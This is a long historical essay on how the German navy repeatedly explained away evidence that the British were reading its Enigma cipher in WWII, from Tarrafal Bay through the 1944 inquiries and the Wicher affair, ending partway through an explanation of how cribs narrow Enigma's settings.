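# How compromised organizations explain away evidence of espionage

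## What does it mean to explain away evidence of espionage?

An organization whose secrets an adversary is reading will usually notice something odd eventually. Often it investigates, settles on a cause unrelated to the system it relies on, and keeps using that system. Wartime cipher offices, intelligence agencies with a traitor on staff, and companies with intruders in their networks have all done this. One of the better documented cases is the German navy's handling of Enigma, the machine that enciphered its radio messages in the Second World War.

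On the night of 27 September 1941, the German submarines U-68 and U-111 met in Tarrafal Bay, a remote anchorage in the neutral Portuguese islands of Cape Verde, to transfer torpedoes from one to the other. As they were leaving, a British submarine appeared at the mouth of the bay, fired at U-68 and missed. It later collided with a third German boat, U-67, which was on its way to join them. Admiral Karl Dönitz, who commanded the U-boats and had arranged the meeting by enciphered radio, had to explain how the British came to be there. In his entry for 28 September in *F.d.U./B.d.U.'S War Log*, the daily record of his command, he wrote that they were unlikely to have come to so isolated a place by chance. He thought it more likely "that our cypher material is compromised" or that there had been some other breach of security.

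He was right. British codebreakers had deciphered a message in which U-111 named the bay. The naval staff nevertheless declared the cipher secure four weeks later.

Six kinds of explanation were open to the staff, and the same six come back, in different dress, in nearly every later case.

| Explanation | What it would mean at Tarrafal Bay | What the navy would have to change |
|---|---|---|
| Broken system | The British could work out Enigma's settings for themselves and had read the messages about the meeting | The machine, or the way operators used it |
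| Captured keys | The British had taken the current list of settings from a German vessel | The settings |
| Insider | Someone with authorized access to the messages had told the British | The people with access |
| Enemy sensors | Radio bearings, aircraft or watchers on shore had given the boats away | The boats' routes and their use of radio |
| Chance | The British submarine was looking over likely anchorages and happened on them | Nothing |
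| Ordinary fault | A German mistake, such as a muddled timetable, had produced the encounter | The faulty procedure or part |

Ordinary fault is a weak explanation for what happened at Tarrafal Bay. U-67 had arrived a night early, which puzzled Dönitz, but a mix-up over dates could hardly have brought a British submarine there. Ordinary fault is a far more plausible explanation when the trusted system is a computer network, because networks malfunction every day without being attacked.

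Sensible people can believe the innocent explanations. U-68's commander decided that his attacker was Portuguese. People on shore had watched the two U-boats anchor, a boat had come out to ask their nationality, and a second had brought a letter, which he refused and took for an ultimatum. He supposed that the coast guard had then called up a destroyer and a submarine. The submarine was the British *Clyde*, and he even noted that it looked very like her.

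A system is compromised when an adversary can read or take what the system exists to protect. An anomaly is an observation that an organization would not expect if its system were secure, such as a British submarine in an empty bay, or convoy after convoy failing to meet the submarines waiting for it. An organization explains away such an observation when it attributes the anomaly to a cause that leaves the trusted system intact, without testing whether the system is compromised.

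The last part of that definition matters because innocent explanations are often true. Someone who tests the system properly, finds it sound and then blames chance has explained the anomaly rather than explained it away. An explanation is "innocent" here if it clears the system, even if it blames a traitor, because a staff can keep using its cipher machine while it looks for one.

Dönitz came close to explaining an anomaly away twelve days before the news from Tarrafal Bay. On 16 September he wrote that his patrol lines, rows of submarines strung across a convoy's expected path, kept missing their targets, and that the enemy must be learning where the lines were "by methods as yet undiscovered by us". He then reviewed the recent precautions. Fewer people knew about operations, map references in messages had their own cipher, and only departments that needed the key still had it. He thought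 these measures justified assuming that the enemy was getting nothing from the communications service, and he ordered another patrol line. Most of the precautions guard against an insider. The cipher for map references might have hindered a codebreaker, but he cited no test of whether it did.

### How Enigma worked, and two ways to lose it

Distinguishing a broken cipher system from captured keys requires some knowledge of the Enigma machine. When an operator pressed a letter on the keyboard, a current ran through the machine and lit a lamp showing the cipher letter. *Solving the Enigma* (Wilcox, 2024) traces the current's path. It passed through a plugboard, where cables swapped letters in pairs, and then through three rotors, wheels whose internal wiring joined each of 26 contacts on one side to a different contact on the other. A reflecting plate sent it back through the rotors by another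 path and out through the plugboard. At least one rotor moved a step with every key press, so typing the same letter twice often produced two different cipher letters. A recipient whose machine had the same settings typed in the cipher text and read off the original.

Those settings were the key, which sender and receiver shared and changed regularly. Operators used a key list to look up each day's rotors and their order, the position of the movable ring on each rotor, and the letters to join on the plugboard. Each message then began from its own starting position. The navy chose three rotors from a set of eight, which gives 8 × 7 × 6 = 336 arrangements, and each arrangement has 26 × 26 × 26 = 17,576 starting positions. That makes about 5.9 million combinations without the plugboard, where ten cables allow about 150 trillion different wirings. Miller (2019), in *The Cryptographic Mathematics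 of Enigma*, attributes the Germans' misplaced confidence partly to the number of possible keys.

So owning an Enigma was not enough to read its messages. Polish mathematicians worked out the wiring of the army's rotors in the early 1930s, with help from documents that a German traitor had sold to the French, and had copies of the machine built. They still had to find the settings for every message. Codebreakers needed a way to rule out many wrong settings at once, and a crib provided one. A crib is a stretch of plain text that codebreakers correctly guess corresponds to a piece of cipher text. O'Reilly's *Appendix I. Cribs, Menus, and Bombe Set-Up* gives the example of a shore station whose message at seven every morning began "The weather in the Bay of Biscay will be". If the crib has a G where the cipher text has an L, any setting that fails to turn G into L is wrong. The bombe, a machine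 that the mathematicians Alan Turing and Gordon Welchman designed at Bletchley Park, the British codebreaking centre, ran through the rotor positions and discarded those that contradicted the crib, leaving only a few for people to check.

In May 1941 a British boarding party took an Enigma machine, codebooks and key lists from the submarine U-110, whose crew had jumped overboard believing it was about to sink. Wilcox writes that while those lists lasted, Bletchley Park did not need its bombes and could read the cipher Dönitz used to command his boats as soon as the Germans could. Decryption took longer afterwards. The Naval Submarine League's *U-Boat Crypto Security, October, 1941*, a digest of an article by the historian Timothy Mulligan, puts the delay at 41 hours in September and 26 in October.

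Captured keys become useless once the list runs out or the navy issues a new one, but new keys don't stop an adversary who can work out any day's key himself. The German staff relied on this distinction, so they could accept that the British might have an Enigma machine and still doubt that the British could read much with it.

The distinction is sound but less clear in practice, because a theft of keys may help codebreakers even after the keys expire. The British recovered two of the German navy's extra Enigma rotors from U-33 in February 1940 and a third from U-13 that May, but they still could read very little because they lacked cribs. Much of the text had already gone through a codebook before an operator typed it into Enigma, which made it hard to guess. U-110 supplied the missing books along with the keys, and Bletchley Park went on reading messages after the captured key lists had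 expired.

### Not seeing, not telling, not believing

An organization that has no evidence of espionage has a detection problem and has not explained anything away. This can happen when an enemy reads its radio traffic, because copying a signal neither changes it nor takes anything the sender would miss. Evidence appears only when the enemy acts on what it has read.

Sometimes a member of the organization sees evidence of a compromise, but the news never reaches anyone who could use it. The British boarded U-110 in sight of some of its crew in the water, then went to great lengths to convince the survivors that the boat had sunk before anyone boarded it. According to Wilcox, Dönitz received word that the code was safe.

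After Tarrafal Bay, by contrast, reports from the boats reached Dönitz within hours. He recorded his suspicion the same day and passed it to the naval staff. Specialists then examined the evidence and attributed it to an innocent cause. This is the strangest of the three failures, and the one that needs explaining, because one more report might not have corrected it.

Incomplete information can still mislead an organization at this later stage, though. According to the Naval Submarine League, when the staff asked whether the British had captured the keys, they considered the supply ship *Gedania* and the submarine U-570, and judged that both radio crews had had time to destroy at least the most important code books. That account of the inquiry does not mention U-110, whose radio crew had destroyed neither the machine nor the books. The staff could only consider the losses they had heard of,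 and what they had heard made the innocent explanation look stronger than it was.

An adversary can also help an organization explain away evidence by supplying a cover story, a false but plausible source that hides the real one. The British took care to do this. Most commonly, Wilcox explains, they flew a reconnaissance aircraft over an area that deciphered messages had already pointed to, and attacked afterwards. Because there really had been an aircraft, the Germans reasonably concluded that it had spotted them.

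The Germans also had some reason to blame direction finding, which locates a transmitter by taking bearings on its signal. Direction finding combined with the study of traffic patterns had substantial successes even when Bletchley Park could not read the German navy's messages. The sensors that the Germans suspected existed and worked, but they did not account for everything.

### The trouble with knowing how it ended

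Historians can call the 1941 inquiry a mistake because secret British records later became public and showed what Bletchley Park had been reading. Most of the familiar cases come to light in a similar way, when someone eventually proves the compromise and researchers go back through the files looking for warnings. An organization that investigates an anomaly and correctly blames chance may leave only a short memorandum that historians have no reason to look for. If it wrongly blames chance and never finds out, it leaves no case to study. The surviving record therefore shows how an inquiry can go wrong, but it is very poor evidence of how often innocent explanations are wrong.

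Dönitz's career includes one probable example of a correct dismissal. In April 1941 he worried that the enemy might have his ciphers. The Naval Submarine League judges the worry premature and "apparently" needless, since the capture of U-110 was still a month away. Its article covers this episode in two sentences and spends most of its length on the mistaken inquiry of October.

The same belief could also be true at one time and false a few months later. In February 1942 the Atlantic U-boats switched to a four-rotor Enigma, and Bletchley Park could not read their messages again until 13 December. That September, British interrogators recorded a captured U-boat radioman assuring another prisoner that nobody could crack the navy's code. The Naval Submarine League quotes him as an example of misplaced faith, and his faith was misplaced for the war as a whole. But he happened to be right about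 the Atlantic boats' traffic that month and was wrong by Christmas, though his reasons were no better in September than in December.

Hindsight also makes the evidence look cleaner. According to *F.d.U./B.d.U.'S War Log*, Dönitz's boats attacked two convoys in the last ten days of September 1941. He believed they had sunk all but one small steamer of a convoy off West Africa, and three boats claimed 18 ships from another heading north from Gibraltar. The claims were uncertain, and he noted that the tonnage would need checking with the commanders. But they were the evidence he had, and if the enemy could read his orders, it had apparently let these sinkings happen. A reader who knows that the enemy was reading them can easily pick out the British submarine at Tarrafal Bay, but for the officers who kept the log it was one item in a fortnight of fog, engine trouble, lost contacts and sinkings.

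## Why did the German navy's inquiries keep clearing Enigma?

The inquiry of October 1941 was one of a series between 1940 and 1944. The German navy investigated Enigma's security after lost ships, missed convoys, ambushed meetings and a tip from inside the US Navy Department, and each time it decided the cipher was sound. In *Search for Security*, the historian Rebecca Ratcliff studied several of the investigations whose papers survive. She concludes that the investigators used flawed methods, would not seriously consider rather obvious signs, and blamed Allied agents and, above all, Allied radar and other location equipment.

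Much of that criticism is right, though it is a little hard on the earliest inquiries, which reached more or less the correct answer. Across the inquiries, investigators usually asked whether the enemy had captured Enigma's keys instead of whether the enemy could break Enigma. When they found another way the enemy could have learned something, they generally assumed the enemy had learned it that way.

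### U-13 and the *Bismarck*

Ludwig Stummel, the signals officer responsible for the security of the naval ciphers, spent several weeks in 1940 investigating a handful of incidents, including the loss of U-33 in shallow water in the Firth of Clyde. He spoke mainly to the navy's own cipher specialists and found no leak. He reasoned that the enemy could capture some of Enigma's many parts without gaining the rest, and the navy printed its most important cipher papers in water-soluble ink.

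In May, the navy lost U-13. A convoy that the U-boats were hunting had changed course, and Dönitz wanted to know whether the lost boat was the reason. Erhard Maertens, who would take charge of naval communications the following year, answered that this would have required four things. The crew would have had to leave the machine intact with its settings undisturbed, and the soluble ink would have had to fail to dissolve. The enemy would have had to work out how the settings in use differed from the printed list, and then get the right intelligence out of the messages in time to move a convoy. Maertens thought each of these unlikely and the combination impossible.

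His conclusion was roughly right, because the British could read very little naval Enigma in 1940, but his argument for it was poor. Failures like these tend to happen together, since a crew that abandons ship in a panic is likely to leave the machine set up and leave the papers dry. He also considered only one way a cipher could be compromised, the capture of a working set of keys.

The navy did try to check. It sent aircraft to bomb the wreck, and one crew reported that buoys marked the spot. The investigators took the buoys as a sign that nobody had raised the boat, but divers can search a wreck where it lies, so the buoys were little evidence that nobody had searched it.

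The battleship *Bismarck* sank on 27 May 1941, less than three weeks after the British had boarded U-110. This time Kurt Fricke of the naval war staff investigated, and the navy changed some of its cipher procedures. David Kahn's *Seizing the Enigma* (1991) reports that Fricke argued the movements of British ships gave no indication that the British were reading German messages. This was fair for the *Bismarck* herself, since decrypts played no significant part in sinking her, according to a participant's account hosted by the US Department of Defense. But decrypts did lead the British to seven tankers and supply ships sent to support her cruise, and those losses were much better evidence that the British were reading the cipher than the loss of the battleship was.

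### The captured submarine

Early in September 1941 Dönitz told the naval war staff that the enemy might have his code. According to the Naval Submarine League, the staff replied on 19 September that penetration of the cipher "does not come into question". The staff also authorized more security measures and a full investigation, but Dönitz didn't receive the report until five weeks after the staff had ruled out a break.

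Maertens, who now headed naval communications, dealt first with U-570, which had surrendered south of Iceland in August. British interrogators found her crew's inexperience "most striking", according to a report reproduced by the U-boat Archive. Dönitz knew the boat had been captured because his radio interceptors had picked up messages from the aircraft and the armed trawler that brought her in.

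In his report of 18 October Maertens wrote that "a current reading of our messages is not possible". On the next page he allowed that it was possible if the British had found the machine and all the key papers intact. Submarines carried two or three months of settings, so a complete set from U-570 could have served the British until about the end of October. But since June, commanders had been given a keyword by word of mouth that altered the printed settings, and the British would have needed to get that from a prisoner or an unauthorized note. If they had it too, Maertens wrote, the navy would have to accept that the enemy was reading its messages.

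This is more candid than the opening verdict suggests. Maertens set out the conditions under which the enemy could read the cipher, then judged that they had probably not been met, because the radio crew had had time to destroy the most important books. He had no way to check this. British newspapers implied that the crew had had enough time, and in December Dönitz passed on word from a "special source" that the crew had destroyed the cipher material. The source may have been prisoners writing home in a prearranged code. The Naval Submarine League does not rule out that British intelligence let the news through or supplied it. In fact the crew had missed some papers, including copies of enciphered signals together with their German texts.

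Maertens's investigation of U-570 mattered less than it seemed to, because the British had been reading the traffic since before that submarine surrendered, thanks largely to what they had taken from U-110 and from German weather ships.

### Four cases and four innocent sources

The larger report reached Dönitz on 24 October. The staff had collected the evidence that the British might be reading the naval ciphers, chosen four cases, and considered each separately to find the most probable source of the enemy's knowledge.

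The first case was a British message of 6 September, which placed U-boats in southern Atlantic waters while they were still on their way there and keeping radio silence. The staff compared it with British summaries of U-boat positions for several other dates, which direction finding and sightings could account for. They also found that the three boats had radioed their positions earlier, west of Spain, and that one had sunk a Dutch tanker on the way. From this the British could have inferred where the boats were heading. This is the best reasoning in the report, because the staff tied the British knowledge to particular transmissions and a particular sinking, in steps anyone can follow. But they showed only that the British could have managed without decrypts.

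Tarrafal Bay was the second. U-111 had named the bay in a message of 23 September, four days before the meeting, and Maertens wrote that if the British had read it they would have tried to disturb the meeting. A British submarine did disturb it, but Maertens avoided concluding that the message had been read by pointing to how badly the attack had gone. Three U-boats were converging on the bay, and the British had sent one submarine, which hit nothing. He reasoned that an enemy who knew the time and place would have laid a proper trap, so the submarine was more likely to have been looking over anchorages that U-boats might use on their way south.

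A well-laid ambush would have been stronger evidence of a leak than a bungled one, so the bungling should have eased suspicion a little. But failed attacks were ordinary. In the same week, *F.d.U./B.d.U.'S War Log* records U-107 missing with four torpedoes and U-68 missing a destroyer with two. Maertens asked how likely a failed attack was if the British had read the message, but he also needed to ask how likely a lone submarine touring anchorages was to reach that bay on that night.

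The delay in reading messages also made an ambush harder to arrange. At September's average of 41 hours, the British would have read U-111's message on about the 25th, leaving them about two days to get a warship to the Cape Verde Islands. Maertens had assumed that if the British could read the cipher at all, they read it at once and always had enough ships in the right place. He was also less likely to hear of a perfect ambush, because it would have left fewer witnesses to report it.

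The third case was the possible capture of Enigma machines from U-570 and the supply ship *Gedania*. The staff conceded that this made simultaneous reading a "theoretical" possibility, but it relied on the destruction of the code books and on the keyword. It thought that unless the British had every main element, they would face a great deal of trial and error with little chance of success. That fairly described the task for a person with pencil and paper, but Bletchley Park used machines to do the trial and error.

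In the last case, German codebreakers had deciphered a British directive of 17 September that routed merchant ships on either side of St Paul's Rocks, a group of islets in the mid-Atlantic. The routing seemed to reflect knowledge of where U-boats were patrolling. Dönitz used what was apparently the same directive to station U-108 along a line from Cape Verde to the rocks on 24 September. The staff attributed the British knowledge to sightings by ships, air reconnaissance of the routes U-boats took to and from port, excellent direction finding and businesslike staff work, but the Naval Submarine League's account mentions no particular sighting or bearing that would explain the directive. The staff added that too many Germans had access to the codes "to preclude the possibility of betrayal".

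The navy had some reason to suspect spies. While the report was being prepared, German monitors heard much more radio traffic from Allied agents whenever a German warship passed through the Kattegat, the strait between Denmark and Sweden. German military headquarters also had serious leaks. Maertens told Dönitz in his covering letter that the cipher did not appear to be broken.

The US Navy's codebreakers later faced the same problem as Maertens, with an Allied cipher. Their history, *Compromise of Allied Codes and Ciphers by German Naval Communication Intelligence*, explains that an enemy who takes elementary precautions disguises what he gets from decrypts well enough that other sources remain possible. Proof comes only when he slips, for instance by quoting a message so closely that the wording could have come from nowhere else. Without such proof, people are naturally reluctant to order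 complicated and expensive changes. By this standard Maertens did not have proof, but he reported that the question was closed when he could have reported that it was open.

### A wrong verdict and a useful precaution

The navy changed its cipher anyway. It had already planned to give the Atlantic U-boats a separate key called Triton, and the staff thought the capture of U-570 made the change more urgent. Some vessels were using Triton by 5 October 1941, and the staff restricted it to eight naval commands and six U-boat flotillas.

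The Naval Submarine League's digest of Timothy Mulligan's study credits Triton with restoring German security for the next year, but the dates do not support that. Triton began in October 1941 as a new list of settings for the existing three-rotor machine, and Bletchley Park lost the Atlantic traffic only when the four-rotor machine followed in February 1942. The separate key and the shorter list of recipients were therefore not enough to shut the British out. The change of machine did that, and the navy made it after its experts had certified the old one.

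Meanwhile, Dönitz was not satisfied. In October all 15 Allied convoys got past his patrol lines. In late November he noted in his log that single boats found convoys but that, with one exception, patrol lines found only convoys that a boat had already reported. He rejected chance as the explanation because, in the U-boat Archive's translation, "coincidence cannot always be on one side".

He then considered how the British might be locating his lines. Betrayal was hardly possible, because so few people knew. Decryption was "out of the question", because the naval war staff kept examining the matter and said so. The British might be combining sightings with the study of radio traffic, but he could not investigate what they could learn that way. There was no evidence so far that they were using radar. He concluded that these possibilities together did not explain his experience.

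When none of the remaining explanations fits the facts, the right one has usually been ruled out too early. Dönitz had ruled out decryption on the authority of the people who had just cleared Enigma. He did what he could himself by changing tactics. He put the boats into loose groups that kept moving, but he still had to direct them by radio. He also decided to ask for an officer from the radio intercept service to join his staff.

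### Early 1943: Resistance papers and the Rotterdam radar

Once the British could read Triton again, the anomalies returned. For two and a half weeks in January 1943, Kahn writes, the U-boats found no convoys on the North Atlantic routes to Britain. In February, apart from chance encounters, only single boats at the ends of the patrol lines sighted convoys, as if the convoys were steering around the lines. Allied destroyers surprised U-459 while it was refuelling an Italian submarine some 300 miles east of St Paul's Rocks, far from any destroyer base or normal convoy lane. German codebreakers were also reading Allied reports of suspected U-boat positions, and Dönitz did not like how much those reports contained.

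Maertens investigated again and cleared Enigma again. He pointed out that the Allied reports gave direction finding as their source, though this relied on the enemy's own account. Papers from a French Resistance agent's radio station showed that the Allies were learning when U-boats left port and whether they were bound for the North or the South Atlantic, which let them estimate later movements with some accuracy. He also argued that the British information about two groups of U-boats, Dolphin and Falcon, was too vague to have come from decrypts.

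Like the argument about the trap, the argument from vagueness works only if the codebreakers saw everything. At this stage of the war Bletchley Park could read U-boat messages only for stretches at a time, and often late. The Germans also disguised the map references inside their messages, and the Allies did not capture the book used to do this until they took U-505 in June 1944. A codebreaker could decipher every word of an order and still be unsure which square of ocean it meant. British reports could therefore be imprecise even if the cipher was broken.

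The intercepted reports were sometimes precise. On 18 April, one put 20 U-boats in an area of roughly 360 by 260 nautical miles, where the Titmouse group had 18.

A chance discovery had meanwhile given Maertens a persuasive alternative to the theory that Enigma was broken. On 2 February the Germans recovered a new kind of radar from a British bomber shot down at Rotterdam. It used a wavelength of 9.7 centimetres, but the U-boats' warning receivers were tuned to the 1.5 metres of earlier sets. An aircraft with the new radar could therefore find and attack a surfaced submarine without alerting the crew. British aircraft had begun doing this in the Bay of Biscay, which U-boats from the French bases had to cross.

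Dönitz had no evidence that the Allies were using the new radar set in the Atlantic, but he could not rule it out. He wrote in his log that, with two or three doubtful exceptions, the enemy seemed to locate U-boats mainly by airborne radar and use that information to divert convoys. When convoy SC 127 avoided a patrol line in April, he thought the most likely cause was a location device "whose effect cannot be observed by our boats". No U-boat report could have contradicted that, because even a crew that detected no radar signals could be assumed to have been located by the new radar.

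Yet radar did help sink submarines. The Naval History and Heritage Command's *Battle of the Atlantic Volume 3 Technical Intelligence From Allied Communications Intelligence* treats airborne radar as the U-boat's chief enemy in direct combat. Direction finding was also a real threat, because U-boats used their radios so much. The investigators' mistake was to treat radar and direction finding as alternatives to decryption, when the Allies used all three together. The Allies could use a decrypt to choose which stretch of ocean to search, then find the boat with radar. Proof that radar had found a particular U-boat therefore didn't explain why the aircraft had been searching there.

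Missed convoys were weaker evidence of a broken cipher than Dönitz supposed. Kahn notes that two out of three convoys escaped detection in August and September 1942, when the British could not read the Atlantic traffic, but fewer than half did in the first five months of 1943, when they often could. The number of U-boats at sea and the reach of Allied aircraft also affected how many convoys escaped. Dönitz was right to suspect the cipher, but he relied partly on evidence that would have misled him when the British could not read the traffic.

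Success at sea misled Dönitz in March 1943. His U-boats sank ships twice as fast as the Allies could build them, and he became certain that his messages were secure, according to the Naval Submarine League. That same month, the Allies had gone for days without solving any of them.

Dönitz's doubts had returned by 27 April. An Allied report had placed five U-boats near a spot where boats had been refuelling. This troubled him because nobody had used a radio there for several days, so direction finding could not have located them. A few days later he dismissed Maertens, though for reasons that went beyond ciphers, and replaced him with Stummel. Stummel maintained that "repeated and thorough investigations" had proved Enigma unbreakable. Dönitz apparently believed him, since in June he told the Japanese ambassador that a new direction-finding system was causing the losses.

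In 1943 the navy approved separate key nets for different regions, because the chief of the naval war staff admitted that the enemy might have captured something. But unlike in 1941, it had no new cipher system nearly ready to make up for the mistaken verdict. In May Dönitz withdrew most of his boats from the North Atlantic. He blamed radar, and the navy dismissed the persistent rumours of broken codes as Allied propaganda aimed at the crews' morale.

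### The message from Switzerland

In August 1943 the navy received a different kind of evidence, a message that the Abwehr, German military intelligence, forwarded through its station in Switzerland. *Naval Enigma compromise and the spy in the United States Department* (Chris Intel Corner, 2014) prints the text from a captured file. According to the message, the Americans had been deciphering the naval codes used for orders to U-boats for several months and were reading all the orders. The source was a Swiss-American secretary in a high position in the US Navy Department. It is unclear whether this person was working for the Abwehr or had talked to the Swiss, who passed the information on.

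Until then, the investigators had only indirect evidence, drawn from where Allied ships and aircraft turned up or from what Allied signals contained. Radar or direction finding could explain that evidence, but not a person in Washington describing decryption. The message came through an independent channel, a source of evidence that does not depend on the suspected system or on the people who run it. If Enigma was still secure, the only explanations left were that the source was mistaken or lying.

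Those explanations were not absurd, since the claim came from a single report by someone the investigators could not question, and wartime intelligence services collected many worthless reports. The naval war staff's diary for 10 August called the claim "very improbable" and recorded that another careful check was under way. The security department answered that continuous reading was out of the question. It conceded that the enemy might have recovered cipher material from a sunken U-boat, and it ordered all holders to alter their settings with a new keyword, Andromeda. A Times Higher Education review of Ratcliff's later book says that the navy took little action. The action it did take was a precaution against captured key lists, a danger the source had not mentioned.

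Other evidence from the same days fitted the message. U-604 was in trouble off Brazil after an air attack, and Allied aircraft repeatedly broke up two other boats' attempts to reach her. *German Fears of the Compromise of Their Naval Cipher*, a history by the American codebreakers who were reading the traffic, reports that they solved the message arranging the first meeting on the day it was sent. On 4 August German interceptors picked up an Allied report of a motionless submarine at exactly the latitude of the meeting place, about 50 nautical miles west of it. The war staff's diary attributed the attacks to systematic searches by enemy aircraft.

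On 11 August the staff discussed a sharp drop in British aircraft over the Bay of Biscay, which had come when almost no submarines were crossing. The chief of staff remarked that this might again raise the suspicion that the enemy was learning of the orders to U-boats, but the staff noted that the necessary measures were already in hand.

One of the measures helped a little. Headquarters told the boats off Brazil to use the settings reserved for officers, which enciphered a message twice, when arranging their next meeting, and the Americans needed eight days to read the reply. But U-185, one of the rescuers, still sank on the way home, at a refuelling point the Americans had known about for three days.

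In September the captured commander of U-199 got a warning home in a coded letter. He reported that the enemy had known a meeting point from the content of a message, and he called it betrayal in radio control.

### The meeting points of 1944

The navy came closest to alarm in March 1944. It had lost the tanker *Charlotte Schliemann* in the Indian Ocean in February, and on 12 March her replacement, the *Brake*, sank too. The commander of U-532, who had been the last to see the *Charlotte Schliemann*, watched the *Brake* sink before he had finished taking on supplies. He radioed that provisionings had presumably been "systematically compromised". That morning the intercept service had warned that the enemy was interfering with a meeting 480 miles south of Cape Town. By evening a U-boat had surfaced there and found a large patch of oil where UIT-22, a former Italian submarine, should have been.

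The American codebreakers tried to see the problem as the Germans would. They found that U-boats had reported Allied forces at 21 of the 48 major meetings held between September 1943 and March 1944. They judged this pattern too irregular for the Germans to draw a firm conclusion, especially since the Germans already believed that Allied patrols were everywhere. The possible exception was the remote southern Indian Ocean, where the usual explanations were less convincing.

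German headquarters acted within 48 hours. It cancelled meetings and sent new instructions enciphered in special settings. Commanders worked out the settings from the names of particular crew members, whom the message identified by service number. The first group of four boats received their instructions on 14 March. Over the next month, headquarters used this method to send every U-boat at sea a new keyword procedure for the main cipher. None of these measures seemed designed to stop a codebreaker, so the Americans concluded that the Germans feared a stolen machine, talkative prisoners or enlisted men who knew too much.

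Headquarters also ran something close to a test. Its interceptors had deciphered an Allied estimate of a U-boat's position at 1 p.m. on 30 March. That evening headquarters asked the likely boat, U-843, to report her position at that hour and say whether the enemy had seen her. Her reply on 8 April showed that the estimate was very accurate. Her commander knew of no Allied sighting and could point only to encounters with two neutral ships, one Spanish and one Portuguese, earlier in March.

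The American history records considerable concern over this exchange, because the estimate had come from a decrypt. U-843 had reported her own position on 24 March, and the Americans had projected her later position from that report. The Germans had asked the boat the right question, but her answer could not rule out direction finding, because a good bearing on the same transmission could also have produced the estimate. A message giving a false position might have settled the matter, since a bearing would still point to the transmitter, while a decrypt would reveal only the false position. The Germans were reading enough Allied position reports to have had some chance of seeing which position the Allies followed.

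A long investigation of the *Schliemann* and *Brake* sinkings ended in April. The investigators studied the boats' transmissions in the area, the faint radiation from radio receivers, and the known quality of Allied radar. They apparently decided that direction finding and analysis alone could have led the Allies to the ships. As in earlier inquiries, they looked no further once they had an explanation that could account for the losses.

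As in 1941, the navy made a useful change while denying that it needed one. Stummel had begun preparing a separate key for each U-boat, so that far fewer messages would share the same settings. The first boats received theirs around the time of the Normandy landings in June 1944. The Americans thought this was another precaution against theft. It hurt codebreakers badly, because breaking one boat's key took about as much work as breaking a new month of ordinary Enigma traffic. Kahn writes that by February 1945 U-boat command used individual keys for practically all its operational messages, and that the British solved only three of these keys, for brief periods. The American history describes more continued use of the general cipher than Kahn does.

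That February Dönitz told Hitler that the Allies knew about his U-boat groups from radar and betrayal. On 8 May German headquarters announced that it had given the enemy the U-boat cipher keys. American codebreakers, who were still reading the navy's messages, had found no sign in them that the navy ever thought anyone could break the cipher without stealing something first. Germany's wartime code makers accepted that this was possible in 1974, when the British government announced that it had been done.

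## What did German cryptographers know about Enigma's weaknesses?

German army cryptographers had had evidence since 1939 that someone could read Enigma without first stealing anything, which the naval investigators assumed was impossible. Joseph Meyer pieces the story together, largely from postwar Allied interrogations, in *Der Fall WICHER*, a formerly secret article that the US National Security Agency released in 2007.

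### The Wicher affair

After Germany conquered Poland, its forces caught a group of Polish codebreakers who had left Warsaw and crossed into occupied Czechoslovakia. The group was carrying secret papers, including deciphered German messages. Their organization's cover name was apparently Wicher. The prisoners said the Poles had broken Enigma, but their interrogators learned no details of the method. Other captured papers showed that two mathematics students from Posen had received exceptionally large salaries, which suggested that they had solved something valuable.

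The mathematicians who could have explained the method had escaped or were never questioned by the Germans. Poland had involved so few people in the work that the officers who did talk were too senior to know how it was done.

The captured documents went to a Captain Kempe at the army high command. The armed forces had a separate cipher office, where Wilhelm Fenner ran the codebreaking, and the two men were on bad terms. Kempe kept the papers and told Fenner only that they clearly showed that someone had broken Enigma. Even after the war, Fenner would not state as a fact that the Poles had succeeded. His caution was partly excusable, since he had never seen the papers and had only a rival's word for what they showed. But he was also judging his own work, because he had helped to develop the plugboard version of Enigma.

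In response, the army's specialists studied the machine again and found a weakness. Operators were enciphering the starting position of each message twice and sending both versions, which gave codebreakers two encipherments of the same letters. The specialists concluded that exploiting this would take either a special deciphering machine or a long run on punch-card equipment, and they doubted that the Poles had managed either. The Poles had in fact built such a machine, an early bombe. Early in 1940 the army stopped the double encipherment and raised the number of plugboard cables from six to ten.

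Both changes made Enigma stronger, so the Germans could now suppose that whatever the Poles had done would no longer work. Some cryptanalysts instead blamed careless operators for sending many messages from the same starting position. Codebreakers can line up such messages, which they call a depth, and solve them together. With this explanation, too, the Germans could still consider the machine itself secure.

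The army kept asking about Enigma, questioning Poles in Warsaw and Berlin in 1942. In 1943 General Fellgiebel, the head of army signals, ordered another round of questioning. At about that time two Polish officers in a prison camp at Hamburg volunteered that Poland had read Enigma for several years before the war. They said a sudden German change had ended this, but they could not say when. The man sent to question them, Dr Pietsch, "did not bother to get details of the Polish method", according to a colleague, and returned with a vague account. The Germans concluded that the Poles had read some messages years ago and that there was no current threat.

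They could have drawn a different lesson, because a few young mathematicians had solved the machine and, according to the officers, had gone on to France. Nobody had established what the mathematicians had done since. Meyer is inconsistent about whether the navy knew any of this. He places naval representatives at some of the 1943 interrogations, but elsewhere writes that the navy apparently had not heard of the affair.

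### What a crib does to a very large number

German confidence in Enigma rested partly on its huge number of possible settings. According to Ratcliff's *Delusions of Intelligence*, Enigma's makers had sold it in the 1920s as statistically secure. *German Naval Ciphers* (1944), an American naval handbook, calculates roughly 9.3 × 10²² settings for the four-rotor naval machine, based on the choices of rotors, starting positions and plugboard, including 104 ways to set the extra rotor and the reflector. Trying them all at a million per second would take about three billion years.

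That calculation is correct, but it only shows how long trying every key would take. A simple substitution cipher, in which each letter always stands for the same other letter, has about 4 × 10²⁶ keys, thousands of times more than Enigma, yet people solve such ciphers for fun. Thimbleby (2016), in *Human factors and missed solutions to Enigma design weaknesses*, finds it strange that German experts who had ruled out trying every key did not consider what else a codebreaker might do.

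Suppose a codebreaker guesses that the cipher letters TWEQBH conceal WETTER, the German for "weather". Enigma could never turn a letter into itself, so he checks that no letter in WETTER lines up with the same letter in the cipher text. None does, so the guess is still possible. He then picks one setting of the rotors to test. From the wiring he knows how the rotors and reflector would change any letter at each of the six positions, but he doesn't know which letters the plugboard swaps. He supposes that a cable joins W to A.

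1. In the first position W became T. The cable changes W to A. Say the rotors turn A into G. Since T lit up, a cable must join G to T.
2. In the third position T became E. The cable changes T to G. Say the rotors now turn G into M. A cable must join M to E.
3. In the second position E became W. The cable changes E to M. Say the rotors turn M into C. A cable must join C to W.

But W was assumed to be joined to A, and each letter can take only one cable. The codebreaker can therefore rule out every plugboard that joins W to A at this rotor setting, about 4.6 trillion of them, without considering the other nine cables. He then tests the assumptions that W is joined to B, to C and so on, or has no cable. If all 26 assumptions lead to contradictions, the rotor setting is wrong whatever the plugboard.

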